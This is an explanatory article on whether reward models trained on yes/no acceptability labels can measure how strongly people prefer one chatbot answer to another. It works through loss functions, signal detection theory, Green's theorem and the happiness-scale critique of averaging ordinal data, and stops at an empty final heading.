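# Can reward models trained on good/bad labels measure how strongly people prefer one output to another?

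## Acceptability labels, comparisons and what preference intensity means

A reward model is a machine-learning model that scores the outputs of another AI system, usually a language model, to predict how people will judge them. Developers train it on human judgements and then use its scores in place of further judgements, because people could never read everything a language model writes. For the training data, an annotator may mark a single output as acceptable or unacceptable, or may see two outputs for the same prompt and pick the better one. Either way, the trained model produces a continuous score, and the difference between two scores can be read as a measure of how much better one output is than the other. Whether that reading is right for a model trained only on good/bad labels depends on what the labels contain and on what "how much better" means.

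### One prompt, three answers

Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether to mix bleach and vinegar to clean a bathroom. Answer A is excellent. It says no because the mixture gives off chlorine gas, recommends rinsing and airing the room between using one product and the other, and advises anyone who has already mixed them to get into fresh air. Answer B is adequate. It says only no, because the fumes are toxic. Answer C is dangerously wrong. It says yes, because the two together clean better than either alone.

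Suppose an annotator judges three outputs for the same prompt, where A is more thorough than B, and C would get a reader hurt. With acceptability labels (a yes/no judgement on one output seen by itself), the annotator marks A and B yes and C no, which doesn't separate A from B. On a scale from 1 to 7, the same annotator might give them 7, 5 and 1, which puts A above B and leaves a wider numerical gap between B and C than between A and B. With pairwise labels (a judgement that one of two outputs for the same prompt is better), the annotator records A over B, A over C and B over C. These labels give the complete order, but they record a difference in thoroughness the same way as a difference in whether a reader gets hurt. They also don't show which outputs are acceptable. Lambert (2026), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, points out that the chosen answer is often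 only better than the alternative shown, and that both may be wrong.

Detailed labels are easy to convert into simpler ones. *Peering Through Preferences* (2023) had annotators rate both outputs of a pair from 1 to 7, then converted the ratings into comparisons, so a 7 against a 5 became "the first is better". Other annotators grade the comparison itself, on a scale from "A much better" through a tie to "B much better". According to Lambert, developers mostly discard the grade before training and keep only which output was better. The grade then cannot be recovered from a single label.

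### From labels to a number

A typical reward model is a language model with a small extra layer that turns its internal representation of the prompt and the output into one number. Developers can use that number for best-of-N selection, in which a language model writes N outputs for a prompt, the reward model scores them all, and the system returns the highest-scoring one. This doesn't change the language model. Developers can also use the scores to train the language model through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The language model writes outputs for many prompts, the reward model scores each one, and the training algorithm adjusts the language model's weights to make high-scoring outputs more likely.

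Training a reward model means adjusting its weights to minimize a loss, a number that measures how far the model's predictions are from the labels. *Towards a Unified View of Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (Gao, Song and colleagues, 2024) sets out the two losses that matter here. In both, x is the prompt, y is an output and s(x, y) is the number that the reward model produces.

For acceptability labels the loss is binary cross-entropy:

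L = −( ℓ · log p + (1 − ℓ) · log(1 − p) ), with p = σ(s(x, y))

The label ℓ is 1 for acceptable and 0 for unacceptable, log is the natural logarithm, and p is the predicted probability of "acceptable". The logistic function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss is computed for each output separately. If the label is 1, the loss is about 0.11 when p is 0.9 and about 2.30 when p is 0.1.

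For pairwise labels developers usually rely on the Bradley–Terry model, the assumption that the log-odds of preferring one output to another equal the difference of their scores:

P(y⁺ preferred to y⁻) = σ( s(x, y⁺) − s(x, y⁻) )

L = −log σ( s(x, y⁺) − s(x, y⁻) )

Here y⁺ is the output the annotator chose and y⁻ is the one they rejected. If y⁺ scores 2 points higher, the model predicts an 88% chance that the annotator would choose it, and the loss is about 0.13. If y⁺ scores 2 points lower, the loss is about 2.13. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this training as logistic regression on reward differences.

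Of the two losses, only the one for acceptability labels gives a score of zero a meaning. Adding 100 to every score leaves the Bradley–Terry loss unchanged, because the constant cancels in the subtraction. The constant could even differ between prompts, since both outputs in a pair share a prompt. The same addition would make a classifier trained on acceptability labels rate nearly every output as acceptable, because its zero means even odds of "acceptable". Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, give this as the reason why a pairwise model can rank answers and still be unable to tell an acceptable one from an unacceptable one. They propose letting annotators reject every candidate. Rejection is then the zero point, and a positive score means that the answer is preferred to rejection.

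From here on, confidence means the probability p that a classifier assigns to "acceptable". The score is the log-odds (or logit) of that probability, log(p/(1 − p)). For a pairwise model, the score is the reward itself. A score gap is the difference between the scores of two outputs for the same prompt.

| Confidence | Score (log-odds) |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | −4.60 |
| 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 1.10 |
| 0.90 | 2.20 |
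| 0.95 | 2.94 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 |
| 0.999 | 6.91 |

Converting confidence to score stretches the ends of the scale. The step from 0.90 to 0.99 is smaller than the step from 0.50 to 0.90 when measured in confidence (0.09 versus 0.40), but larger when measured in score (2.40 versus 2.20). Suppose a classifier gives the three bathroom answers, A, B and C, confidences of 0.99, 0.95 and 0.01. The score gap is then 1.65 between A and B and 7.54 between B and C.

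### Three senses of intensity

Preference intensity is how strongly people prefer one output to another, and there are at least three ways to understand "how strongly".

Choice share is the fraction of people, or of one person's repeated choices, that favor one output over the other. If 84 of 100 annotators pick A over B, the share is 0.84. Stated strength is a graded answer such as "slightly better" or "much better". Trade-off value is what someone would give up to get the better output, such as time spent waiting, an improvement somewhere else, or money, as in economists' willingness-to-pay questions.

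The share of people who choose an answer can be a poor measure of how strongly they prefer it. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) compares an obvious spelling error with dangerously wrong medical advice. Nearly everyone picks the answer without the flaw in both cases, so the Bradley–Terry model treats the two improvements as equally important. In the bathroom example, suppose annotators compare answer A with a copy that misspells "chlorine". Almost all of them prefer the correct version, but they would probably call it only slightly better, and few would pay a cent for the correction. Almost all of them also prefer A to C, but much more strongly, because following C would fill the room with toxic gas.

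Conversely, annotators can split evenly even when each has a strong preference. If they compare a religious draft of a condolence letter with a secular one, half might choose each, for a choice share of 0.5, although each annotator calls their own choice much better and would give up a good deal to avoid sending the other. Stated strength is also limited, because the scale has a highest rating. Annotators would rate A "much better" than C and a decent joke "much better" than a blank reply, so the ratings can't show whether one difference is larger than the other.

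Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025), in *ResponseRank*, define strength in a fourth way, as the difference between the utilities of two items, where utility is a number that represents how much a person values each. They note that a binary choice conveys only the direction of that difference. Utility can't be observed directly, so choice shares, grades and trade-offs are only indirect evidence about it, and they may not all be evidence about the same quantity. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) goes further and says it is unclear whether any meaningful numerical reward exists beyond the order when comparisons are the only source of information about rewards. Repeated comparisons of the same pair would at least supply a choice share, but Whitfill and Slocum observe that real datasets typically contain one comparison per pair.

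### Order and distance

The psychologist S. S. Stevens introduced the standard vocabulary for this problem in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (1946). He classified scales by how their numbers can be changed without losing information. An ordinal scale records only order. His example is the hardness of minerals, where any renumbering that keeps harder minerals above softer ones is as good as the original. On an interval scale, equal differences between numbers also represent equal differences in the quantity measured. Celsius is an interval scale, and converting it to Fahrenheit multiplies by one constant and adds another, which moves the zero but keeps equal differences equal.

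Larroulet Philippi (2021), in *on measurement scales neither ordinal nor interval*, contrasts survey answers with Celsius temperatures because we do not know whether the distance from "strongly agree" to "agree" is the same as that from "agree" to "neutral". A 1–7 rating of a chatbot's answer has the same weakness, which matters when someone averages the ratings. Suppose one system earns ratings of 5 and 5 on two prompts, and another earns 7 and 2. The first has the higher mean, 5 against 4.5. If we replace every 7 with 12, the ratings stay in the same order, but the second system now has the higher mean, 7 against 5. Stevens thought that banning averages on ordinal scales would probably serve no good purpose, since they often lead to useful results, but he warned that they are in error to the extent that the steps are unequal.

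### When size matters

Picking the best of N answers to a single prompt requires only the order of their scores, so any rescaling that preserves the order selects the same answer. Most other uses depend on more than the order.

RLHF maximizes reward averaged over many prompts, and improving a model's output on one prompt can make its output on another worse. Whitfill and Slocum give an example with two models and three prompts. The first model wins two prompts through better spelling and style, improvements worth 0.2 each. The second wins the remaining prompt by removing a critical medical error, an improvement worth 100. Counting wins favors the first model, even though the second model's improvement is worth far more in total.

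The size of a score gap also matters when developers trade reward against another objective. In *KTO*, Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) write the usual RLHF objective as average reward minus β times a measure of how far the language model has drifted from its starting point. The language model that maximizes this objective gives each output a probability proportional to its original probability times e^(r/β), where r is the reward. A score gap between two outputs therefore multiplies their original odds by e^(gap/β). With β at 1, a gap of 2 multiplies the odds by about 7, and a gap of 4 by about 55, so two reward models that rank outputs identically can produce language models that behave quite differently.

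The same issue arises with risk. Kaufmann and colleagues describe a system that must choose between a mediocre but safe action and one that is usually good but occasionally catastrophic. If the mediocre result is valued at 0, the good one at 1 and the catastrophe at −10, and the chance of catastrophe is 5%, the risky action is better, with an expected value of 0.45. If the catastrophe is valued at −100 instead, the risky action's expected value is −4.05 and the safe action is better, even though the three outcomes are still ranked in the same order.

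A system may also have to decide whether to send an answer at all. Best-of-N selection always returns one, and on a hard prompt it may be the least bad of many poor answers. Rho and Lee describe a customer-service chatbot that would do better to pass such a query to a human agent. That decision requires a standard that is fixed for a given prompt. In their account, the standard varies between prompts and is stricter for a factual question than for a creative one. Unlike pairwise labels, acceptability labels refer directly to such a standard.

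However, good/bad labels are attractive mainly because they are cheaper to collect. Ethayarajh and colleagues call them "more abundant, cheaper, and faster to collect" than preferences. A comparison requires two outputs for the same prompt and someone willing to read both, whereas the user of a product normally sees one answer and can click thumbs up or thumbs down. Gao and colleagues note that in mathematics and programming, developers can label an output by checking the final answer or running tests. Such a label records correctness, though, which is not quite what people prefer.

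### What it would mean for the score to measure intensity

For choice share, we can answer the question numerically by applying σ to the classifier's score gap between two outputs for the same prompt, then comparing the result with the fraction of people who prefer the higher-scoring output. The gap of 1.65 between answers A and B gives σ(1.65) ≈ 0.84, which predicts that 84 in 100 people prefer A, even though the classifier's training labels don't compare any answers with each other. A weaker test is whether larger gaps go with larger shares.

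Grades of stated preference strength are ordinal, so there is no numerical value for a score gap to match. One can still check whether pairs with larger score gaps receive higher grades, including when the pairs come from different prompts.

Trade-off value is the hardest test to pass. The score gap would have to be proportional to what people would give up to get the better output, at the same rate on every prompt. In the bathroom example, the gap between B and C is about 4.6 times the gap between A and B, so someone would have to be willing to give up about 4.6 times as much to get B instead of C as to get A instead of B. All of these tests apply equally to the scores of pairwise models, so each can be used to compare the two kinds of training label.

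## What a yes/no label reveals if judges use a threshold

To turn an acceptability classifier's scores into a choice share, we need an assumption about how people decide between yes and no. The standard assumption is that a judge perceives an output's quality with some error and says "acceptable" if the perceived quality is above a threshold. If so, the fraction of judges who accept an output depends on how far its quality is from the threshold, and we can use the fractions for two outputs to work out how far apart they are in quality.

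The assumption comes from signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people detect faint sights and sounds. Landy's *Signal Detection Theory* describes someone on a foggy night who thinks a person may be walking toward them. The sound of footsteps, a faint outline and a trace of perfume combine into a single number, the strength of the evidence. That number varies between occasions even when the situation is the same, and the observer says "yes" when it exceeds a threshold. *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators* (Goldberger and Rudi, 2026) applies the same model to thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of things like job applicants and language models.

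### From acceptance rates to utility differences

Let u be an output's latent utility (the unobserved quality that judges perceive with noise), t the threshold, w the size of the noise, and e a random error whose distribution is symmetric around zero. A judge says "acceptable" when

u + w·e > t

This is the same as e > (t − u)/w. Because the distribution is symmetric, the chance of that equals the chance that e is below (u − t)/w. If F(z) is the probability that e is below z, the acceptance rate a is

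a = F( (u − t)/w )

Judges accept an output exactly at the threshold half the time, and they accept it more often the higher its utility. Since F always rises, we can run it backwards:

(u − t)/w = F⁻¹(a)

Doing this for outputs A and B and subtracting gives

(u_A − u_B)/w = F⁻¹(a_A) − F⁻¹(a_B)

The threshold cancels, leaving the difference in utility in units of noise. If the noise is logistic, F is the logistic function σ and F⁻¹ is the log-odds.

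Suppose 100 strict annotators label the two safe answers from the bathroom example. Ninety accept A, the thorough answer, and 60 accept B, the bare one. The log-odds are 2.20 for A and 0.41 for B, so A is 1.79 noise units better.

A classifier's score estimates these log-odds. If 90% of the labels for some kind of output are "acceptable" and the classifier's confidence in that label is p, the average cross-entropy loss is −(0.9·log p + 0.1·log(1 − p)), which is lowest at p = 0.9. With enough data, training therefore moves the confidence toward the acceptance rate and the score toward (u − t)/w.

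The method works only because judgements vary. If they didn't, every judge would accept every output above the threshold, and an acceptance rate of 100% would not show how far above it an output was. Some of the variation is between people, and some is within one person who answers differently on different days. *From pairwise comparisons and rating to a unified quality scale* (Pérez-Ortiz, Mikhailiuk and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes this variation, which is a property of the judges, from the sampling error that comes from having too few of them. Adding judges makes the estimated rate more precise by reducing the sampling error, but it does not remove the variation.

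We can measure differences in utility only relative to the noise in the judgements, so their absolute size stays unknown. Goldberger and Rudi show that if we double every utility and the threshold, and halve the precision of the judgements, every predicted probability stays the same. The same is true of comparisons.

### Conditions for the calculation

Measuring the gap this way requires judges to apply the same threshold to both outputs and the noise to be the same size for both, but real judges can break either condition. If the thresholds differ, part of the gap is a difference in standards. If the noise differs, there is no common unit to divide the gap by.

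We also have to know the shape of the noise, though it makes little difference for acceptance rates in the middle of the range. The step from 60% to 90% is 0.99 standard deviations if the noise is logistic and 1.03 if it is normal. The shape matters a lot near 0% and 100%. The step from 99% to 99.9% is 1.27 standard deviations under logistic noise but only 0.76 under normal noise, because extreme errors are more common in a logistic distribution.

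The number of judges also limits how precisely labels can measure a gap. If one group of 100 labels A and another group of 100 labels B, the gap of 1.79 has a 95% interval of about 1.0 to 2.6 from sampling error alone. The problem is worse if all 100 judges accept an output, because its log-odds are then infinite. Landy describes a common fix, which is to add half a response to each count. That gives odds of 100.5 to 0.5 and a score of 5.3. If 1,000 judges had all accepted the output, the same fix would give 7.6, so the score for a unanimous judgement would depend on how many people the developer had asked.

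A developer with only one label per output can't calculate an acceptance rate for each output and has to pool labels from similar outputs. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) discusses this problem for comparisons, where each output typically appears in only one pair. It compares the solution to predicting a new sports team's strength from its composition and funding before it has played. A reward model makes the same kind of prediction from features of the prompt and the output. If it represents two outputs as similar when judges treat them differently, it will get both acceptance rates wrong.

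### From the gap to a choice share

We can't yet infer from a gap of 1.79 how many people would choose A over B, because a comparison may involve more or less noise than a yes/no judgement.

Suppose that "reject" is an option with its own random utility. A judge accepts A if A seems better than rejecting it, so even a yes/no judgement compares two noisy quantities. Models of this kind usually give each option's noise a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve, because the difference between two independent Gumbel variables is logistic. Sun and colleagues derive the Bradley–Terry model from the same assumption about annotators. Yes/no judgements and direct comparisons then contain equal amounts of noise, and the predicted share of judges who prefer A to B is σ(1.79), or 86%. The odds give the same result. Judges accept A at odds of 9 to 1 and B at odds of 1.5 to 1, so the odds that they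 prefer A to B are 9/1.5, or 6 to 1, which is 86%.

Now suppose that the threshold is fixed and each output has independent normal noise. A is 1.28 standard deviations above the threshold and B is 0.25 above it, a gap of 1.03. A comparison combines the noise on both outputs, which makes the noise √2 times as large as in a yes/no judgement. The predicted share of comparisons that favour A is therefore Φ(1.03/√2), or 77%, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

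Trying other combinations shows where the nine-point difference comes from:

| Noise on each output | Threshold | Predicted share for A |
|---|---|---|
| Gumbel | equally noisy | 86% |
| Normal | equally noisy | 85% |
| Logistic | fixed | 77% |
| Normal | fixed | 77% |

Almost all of it depends on whether the threshold is noisy, and hardly any on the shape of the noise.

Goldberger and Rudi allow for cases in between by giving ratings and comparisons separate levels of precision. In their model, the predicted share is Φ(k × 1.03), where k is the precision of comparisons divided by the precision of ratings. The share is 85% if k is 1 and 94% if k is 1.5. A developer can't estimate k from acceptability labels alone, so predicting choice shares requires at least some comparisons.

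Research on image and video quality provides some evidence about k. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues put ratings and comparisons on a single scale, where a one-unit difference means that 75% of observers choose the better item. They found that observers generally confused items more often when rating than when comparing, though the size of the effect varied between datasets. This suggests that k is above 1 and the share is above 85%. However, their observers gave graded ratings of pictures, and yes/no judgements of text could be different.

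### Letting annotators reject everything

In Rho and Lee's method, annotators can reject every candidate, and the reward model treats rejection as an option with its own random utility. The probability of choosing output yᵢ is

P(yᵢ) = e^R(x, yᵢ) / ( 1 + Σⱼ e^R(x, yⱼ) )

where R is the score and the 1 in the denominator stands for rejection. With one output on offer, this reduces to σ(R), the formula for an acceptability label. With two outputs and no option to reject, it becomes the Bradley–Terry formula. One set of scores therefore covers both kinds of judgement.

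If A scores 2.20 and B scores 0.41, the model predicts that 78% of annotators who see both will choose A, 13% will choose B and 9% will reject both. Among those who choose an answer, 86% choose A, the same share as if they couldn't reject both, because the model assumes that the noise is independent. Rho and Lee regard this assumption as a tolerable approximation for a single prompt, but say that closely related options would need a more complicated model.

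To make rejection the zero point, Rho and Lee subtract its utility from every other utility. Each remaining score is then identified, meaning that only one value fits a given set of choice probabilities:

R(x, y) = log P(y) − log P(reject all)

For yes/no labels to measure preference strength this way, the noise must be independent, Gumbel and of a fixed size. Annotators must also sometimes choose the output and sometimes reject everything, because the logarithm of zero is undefined. The utility of rejection is the threshold for that prompt, C(x). We can't separate it from the quality of the output using the data, so a low score may mean a poor answer or a strict standard.

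The labels must also keep their natural proportions if a score of zero is to mean that half of people accept the output. Suppose annotators accept 80% of outputs, and a developer discards acceptances until the two labels are equally common. By Rho and Lee's formula, every score falls by 1.39, so an output that 80% of people accept scores zero. The gap between A and B is still 1.79, so the rebalancing doesn't affect measurements of preference intensity within a prompt.

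The researchers tested the method on film reviews. A small language model wrote continuations of reviews, and a sentiment classifier replaced human annotators, scoring each continuation from −1 (negative) to 1 (positive). Each choice was between two continuations and rejecting both, which scored 0. The researchers added random Gumbel noise to all three scores and recorded the option with the highest total as the choice. They trained the reward model on 10,000 such choices.

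With ordinary best-of-N selection, raising N from 1 to 32 improved the average sentiment but also increased false acceptances (unacceptable outputs with a positive score) from 104 to 210. When good outputs are rare, a larger N mostly adds bad candidates, any of which the reward model might overrate. The proposed remedy generates 16 outputs and returns the best one only if it scores above 0.599. Otherwise it generates 16 more, and the best of all 32 has to score above 0.748. The second threshold is higher because the highest of 32 noisy scores is more likely to be high by luck than the highest of 16.

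This cut false acceptances to 63, and the average sentiment hardly changed (0.466 instead of 0.486). But the share of acceptable outputs that passed fell from 95.4% to 65.7%. When the researchers set the threshold at zero instead, the two-step procedure took an average of 6.16 seconds rather than 7.98, though false acceptances rose slightly to 225.

The experiment is good evidence that training can recover a useful acceptability score when choices follow the assumed model. Because a program generated the labels from that model's formula, the experiment provides no evidence that human choices follow it. The simulated threshold was also the same for every prompt, so the experiment didn't test whether the method works when standards vary.

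### A zero point for every prompt

Pairwise labels can't set a zero point, because adding the same constant, f(x), to every score for a prompt x fits the labels equally well. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which introduced a way to train language models on comparisons without a separate reward model, proves that this also holds when annotators rank many outputs for one prompt.

Suppose a pairwise model scores the bathroom answers A and B at 3 and 1, and two poems written for another prompt at 9 and 8. Subtracting 7 from both poems' scores changes none of the predicted choices between outputs for the same prompt. The labels therefore provide no evidence that the poems respond to their prompt better than A and B respond to theirs.

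This is harmless for RLHF. *Direct Preference Optimization* also proves that two rewards that differ only by f(x) lead to the same optimal language model, and the score gaps are still 2 for the bathroom answers and 1 for the poems. It causes problems when a developer compares raw scores across prompts, for example to keep the best tenth of a dataset or to set a single cut-off below which a chatbot hands the conversation to a person. *From Approximation to Emergence* recommends evaluating pairwise reward models by their accuracy on new comparisons, their calibration and their effect on the trained system, rather than treating the raw score as an absolute utility.

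Image researchers have had the same difficulty. According to Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues, most studies that use comparisons show observers only different versions of the same picture, so each picture gets its own relative scale. Researchers can set the undistorted original of every picture to zero, but errors then build up for versions that are much worse than the original. They can also ask observers to compare versions of different pictures. For language models, this would mean comparing outputs for different prompts, and Sun and colleagues see no inherent advantage in restricting comparisons to a single prompt. Comparisons across prompts would put all the outputs on a common scale but wouldn't show which ones are acceptable.

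Acceptability labels can show how outputs compare both with each other and with the threshold, if the threshold is the same everywhere. *The Benefits of Diversity* (Fageot, Grossglauser and colleagues, 2026) treats a rating as a comparison with an imaginary item whose utility is the threshold, and estimates the threshold on the same scale as the real items. But the data reveal only distances from the threshold, because adding the same amount to every utility and to the threshold fits the data just as well.

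If the threshold differs between prompts, as in Rho and Lee's model, acceptability labels don't make scores comparable across prompts. They replace the unknown f(x) with −C(x), so a score of 2 means that an output is well above what people expect for that prompt. A poem with a score of 2 is not necessarily better than a medical answer with a score of 1.

A zero point also doesn't help pick the best output for a prompt. Goldberger and Rudi found this while designing an algorithm that searches a pool for the best few items and decides at each step whether to ask for a rating or a comparison. An early version unfairly favored ratings because it rewarded learning the average utility of all the items, which only ratings reveal. The average doesn't affect which items are best, so they changed the algorithm to ignore it.

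### Green's theorem

Signal detection theory also has a result about the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve that links yes/no judgements to choices without assuming a particular shape for the noise. To draw the curve for outputs A and B, we would ask judges to label both at many levels of strictness. At each level, we would plot A's acceptance rate on the vertical axis against B's on the horizontal axis. The curve runs from the bottom left corner, where judges are so strict that they accept neither output, to the top right, where they are so lenient that they accept both. If A generally seems better than B, the curve bows upward. Acceptance rates of 90% for A and 60% for B give only one point on it, 0.6 across and 0.9 up.

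In a psychological experiment, A would be a signal such as a faint tone, and B would be its absence. The vertical axis would then show hits, and the horizontal axis would show false alarms.

In two-alternative forced choice, an observer gets two items and must pick the one with the signal. Green's theorem is that an unbiased observer's proportion correct in this task equals the area under the yes/no ROC curve. For our two outputs, the area is the share of choices that go to A. *Triangles in ROC space* (Macmillan and Creelman, 1996) attributes the theorem to a 1964 paper by Green.

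Landy proves this by cutting the area into thin horizontal strips, one for each possible threshold c. The height of a strip is the probability that A's perceived utility falls at c. Its width under the curve is the probability that B's perceived utility falls below c. Multiplying height by width and adding up the strips gives the probability that A's perceived utility is higher than B's, which is the probability that an unbiased observer picks A.

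The textbook case has normal noise of equal size for both items. The distance between their means, in standard deviations, is d′ ("d prime"). If d′ is 1 and signals are as common as non-signals, the best threshold is halfway between the means. The observer then says "yes" to 69% of signals and 31% of non-signals, and so is right 69% of the time. In forced choice, the same observer is right 76% of the time, because the observer has two observations instead of one. The 90% and 60% example has a d′ of 1.03, which is why the prediction for a fixed threshold with normal noise was 77%.

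The theorem requires the whole curve, but labels collected at one threshold give only one point on it. If we assume only that the curve never gets steeper from left to right, the area under a curve through 0.6 across and 0.9 up can be anywhere from 0.65 to 0.875. A popular index that uses triangles to estimate the area from a single point gives 0.77 here. Macmillan and Creelman showed that this index behaves much as if the noise were logistic when discrimination is poor and rectangular when discrimination is good, although most researchers who used it said they chose it because it makes no assumptions about distributions.

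Collecting more points is better. Landy explains that a five-point confidence scale gives four thresholds, since the researcher can count answers of 2 and above as "yes", then 3 and above, and so on. By the same reasoning, a 1-to-7 scale gives six.

However many points there are, the area measures how reliably judges can tell two outputs apart, not how far apart the outputs are. Macmillan and Creelman imagine the distributions of perceived utility drawn on a sheet of rubber. Stretching the sheet sideways, more in some places than in others, changes the distances between utilities but not the fraction of each distribution above the threshold, so the ROC curve stays the same. Green's theorem is therefore a reason to expect that yes/no judgements can predict choice share, but it has no implications for trade-off value. Once judges never confuse two outputs, the area is 1, whether the outputs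 differ by a typo or by a dangerous error.

The same limit applies when developers use an ROC curve to evaluate a classifier. The area under the curve is the probability that a randomly chosen acceptable output scores higher than a randomly chosen unacceptable one. Doubling every score leaves this area unchanged, but it doubles the gap between A and B from 1.79 to 3.58, which raises the predicted choice share from 86% to 97%.

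## Why one set of labels fits many different intensities

The choice shares calculated so far for answers A and B from the bathroom example ranged from 77% to 94%, but we calculated all of them by assuming that a judge's errors about A are independent of their errors about B. In practice, some judges are strict about everything, and some like exactly what others dislike. Without that assumption, acceptance rates of 90% for A and 60% for B are compatible with anywhere from 30% to 100% of people preferring A.

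### From 30% to 100%

Assume only that each judge applies the same threshold to both answers. A judge who accepts A and rejects B must then prefer A, but a judge who accepts both or rejects both could prefer either. Since 90 of 100 judges accept A and only 60 accept B, at least 30 must accept A and reject B. The share who prefer A is lowest when those 30 are the only ones:

| Judges | Label for A | Label for B | Preferred answer |
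|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | acceptable | acceptable | B |
| 30 | acceptable | unacceptable | A |
| 10 | unacceptable | unacceptable | B |

One answer can easily have a much higher acceptance rate even though most people prefer the other. Suppose 100 judges compare answers A and B. Sixty accept both and prefer B because it is shorter. Thirty accept only A, because B gives no advice on what to do instead. Ten reject both because neither recommends a safer cleaner, but they also prefer B because it is shorter. A's acceptance rate is 90% and B's is 60%, but 70% of the judges prefer B.

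At the other extreme, everyone prefers A and only the thresholds differ. *Ranking Items from Discrete Ratings* (Villemaud, Sankagiri and Grossglauser, 2025) studies this case. In its model, all users rank the items in the same order, and each user rates an item positively if its score is above their own threshold. If 60 judges have thresholds below B's score, 30 between B's and A's, and 10 above A's, the acceptance rates are again 90% for A and 60% for B, but A's choice share is 100%.

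The difference can be any size in this case. Villemaud and colleagues point out that applying the same increasing function to every score and every threshold leaves their order unchanged, so all the ratings stay the same. The 30 judges in the middle might reject any answer with a spelling mistake, and B might be a copy of A that misspells "chlorine". They might instead reject any answer that leaves out first aid, which matters much more.

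Two items get different ratings only from users whose thresholds lie between them, so it takes many users to rank items that are close together with yes/no ratings. Villemaud and colleagues prove that the number of users needed for a nearly perfect ranking grows with the square of the number of items. Doubling the number of items therefore quadruples the number of users, whereas the number of comparisons needed for a full ranking only slightly more than doubles. Even more users are needed if the thresholds cluster where there are few items. The users in their model make no errors, so so many are needed only because each score is reduced to a yes or no.

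A developer can narrow the range by having the same people label both answers and recording each person's labels. If, of 100 judges, 54 accept both answers, 36 accept only A, 6 accept only B and 4 reject both, the share who prefer A must be between 36% and 94%. Developers can rarely do this with thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from a product, because each user normally sees only one answer.

### Average utility

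Acceptance rates also don't settle which output people value more on average. Imagine that a chatbot drafts two condolence letters, one plain and one religious. The utility of each letter varies between readers and follows a normal distribution, and readers accept a letter if its utility to them is above zero. They mostly agree about the plain letter, so its utility has a standard deviation of 1. The religious letter divides them, and its standard deviation is 3. If 70% accept the plain letter and 60% accept the religious one, the average utilities are

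plain: Φ⁻¹(0.70) × 1 = 0.52

religious: Φ⁻¹(0.60) × 3 = 0.76

Fewer people accept the religious letter, but it has the higher average because those who like it like it a lot. A classifier that learned these acceptance rates would score the plain letter 0.44 higher, which converts to a prediction that 61% of readers prefer it. But if readers' opinions of the two letters are independent, 53% of them prefer the religious one.

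The trouble is that an acceptance rate depends on the ratio of two unknowns, the distance from the threshold and the spread. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, solve this by adding a second yes/no label with a higher threshold, so that there are two equations for the two unknowns. If z₁ and z₂ are the values of Φ⁻¹ for the acceptance rates at thresholds t₁ and t₂, then

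spread = (t₂ − t₁)/(z₁ − z₂)

mean = t₁ + spread × z₁

The second question about each letter might be whether it is excellent, with a threshold of 1. Then 32% of readers say yes to the plain letter and 47% to the religious one. The difference z₁ − z₂ is 1 for the plain letter and one third for the religious one, which gives the correct spreads of 1 and 3.

Fang and colleagues trained reward models on a mixture of comparisons and these two-threshold labels, using four datasets in which annotators often disagreed. The models outperformed Bradley–Terry and the other methods tested. However, the extra labels came from scores given by other reward models and by language models acting as judges, so the experiments don't show whether people can apply two thresholds consistently. The calculation also assumes a normal distribution, and economists have argued for years about how much results depend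 on such assumptions.

### Bond and Lang on happiness surveys

Surveys often ask people whether they are "very happy", "pretty happy" or "not too happy", and researchers use the answers to compare the average happiness of groups. Bond and Lang (2014) argue in *The Sad Truth About Happiness Scales* that such comparisons are almost never possible without strong assumptions about how happiness is distributed.

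Two thresholds separate the three answers, and Bond and Lang set them to 0 and 1. If happiness is normally distributed in each group, the answers determine each group's mean and standard deviation, as in the calculation for the letters. In one of their examples, 20% of group A are very happy and 25% pretty happy, while 15% of group B are very happy and 30% pretty happy. The remaining 55% of each group are not too happy. Group A's estimated mean is −0.18, lower than group B's −0.14, even though more of group A are very happy and the same share are not too happy. The larger share of very happy people implies a wider spread, and because most people in both groups are below the lower threshold, a wider spread lowers the estimated mean.

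Their main result is that the order of the means can be reversed whenever the spreads differ. The group with the wider spread has more people at both extremes, so stretching the bottom of the happiness scale lowers its mean more than the other group's, and stretching the top raises it more. One of these two stretches will reverse the order if it is large enough. As long as the stretching doesn't move anyone across a threshold, every survey answer stays the same, so the stretched scale fits the data exactly as well as the original.

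If we double every negative utility in the condolence letter example, so that a bad letter hurts twice as much, nobody's labels change and neither does anyone's preference between the letters. But the plain letter's average utility falls to 0.33 and the religious letter's falls to −0.10, which puts the plain letter ahead. Multiplying the negative utilities by 1.35 is enough to make the averages equal.

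In an empirical appendix with the same title, Bond and Lang (2018) set out the conditions for ranking two averages. Without any assumption about the distribution, a three-answer survey shows that group A is happier on average than group B only if nobody in A gives the lowest answer, nobody in B gives the highest, and at least as many people in A give the highest answer as people in B give the middle one. By the same reasoning, yes/no labels show that people like one output more on average only if everyone accepts it and nobody accepts the other. If even one person rejects the output that everyone else accepts, that person might dislike it enough to reverse the ranking.

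If we assume both distributions are normal on some common scale, we can be sure which mean is higher only if the standard deviations are exactly equal. A statistical test can reject equality but never confirm it. Both approaches also require the two groups to use the same thresholds. Bond and Lang examined nine prominent findings from happiness research. None met the first set of conditions, the standard deviations differed in every case, and common thresholds were rejected wherever the data allowed a test.

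Some of the reversals are large. In the 2014 paper, Ghana fell from the happiest country in the world to the third least happy when Bond and Lang switched from a distribution with a long upper tail to one with a long lower tail. In a later draft that year, they note that the argument is purely statistical and applies equally to restaurant cleanliness grades or a patient's rating of pain. It therefore also applies to labels for chatbot answers.

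### How extreme does the rescaling have to be?

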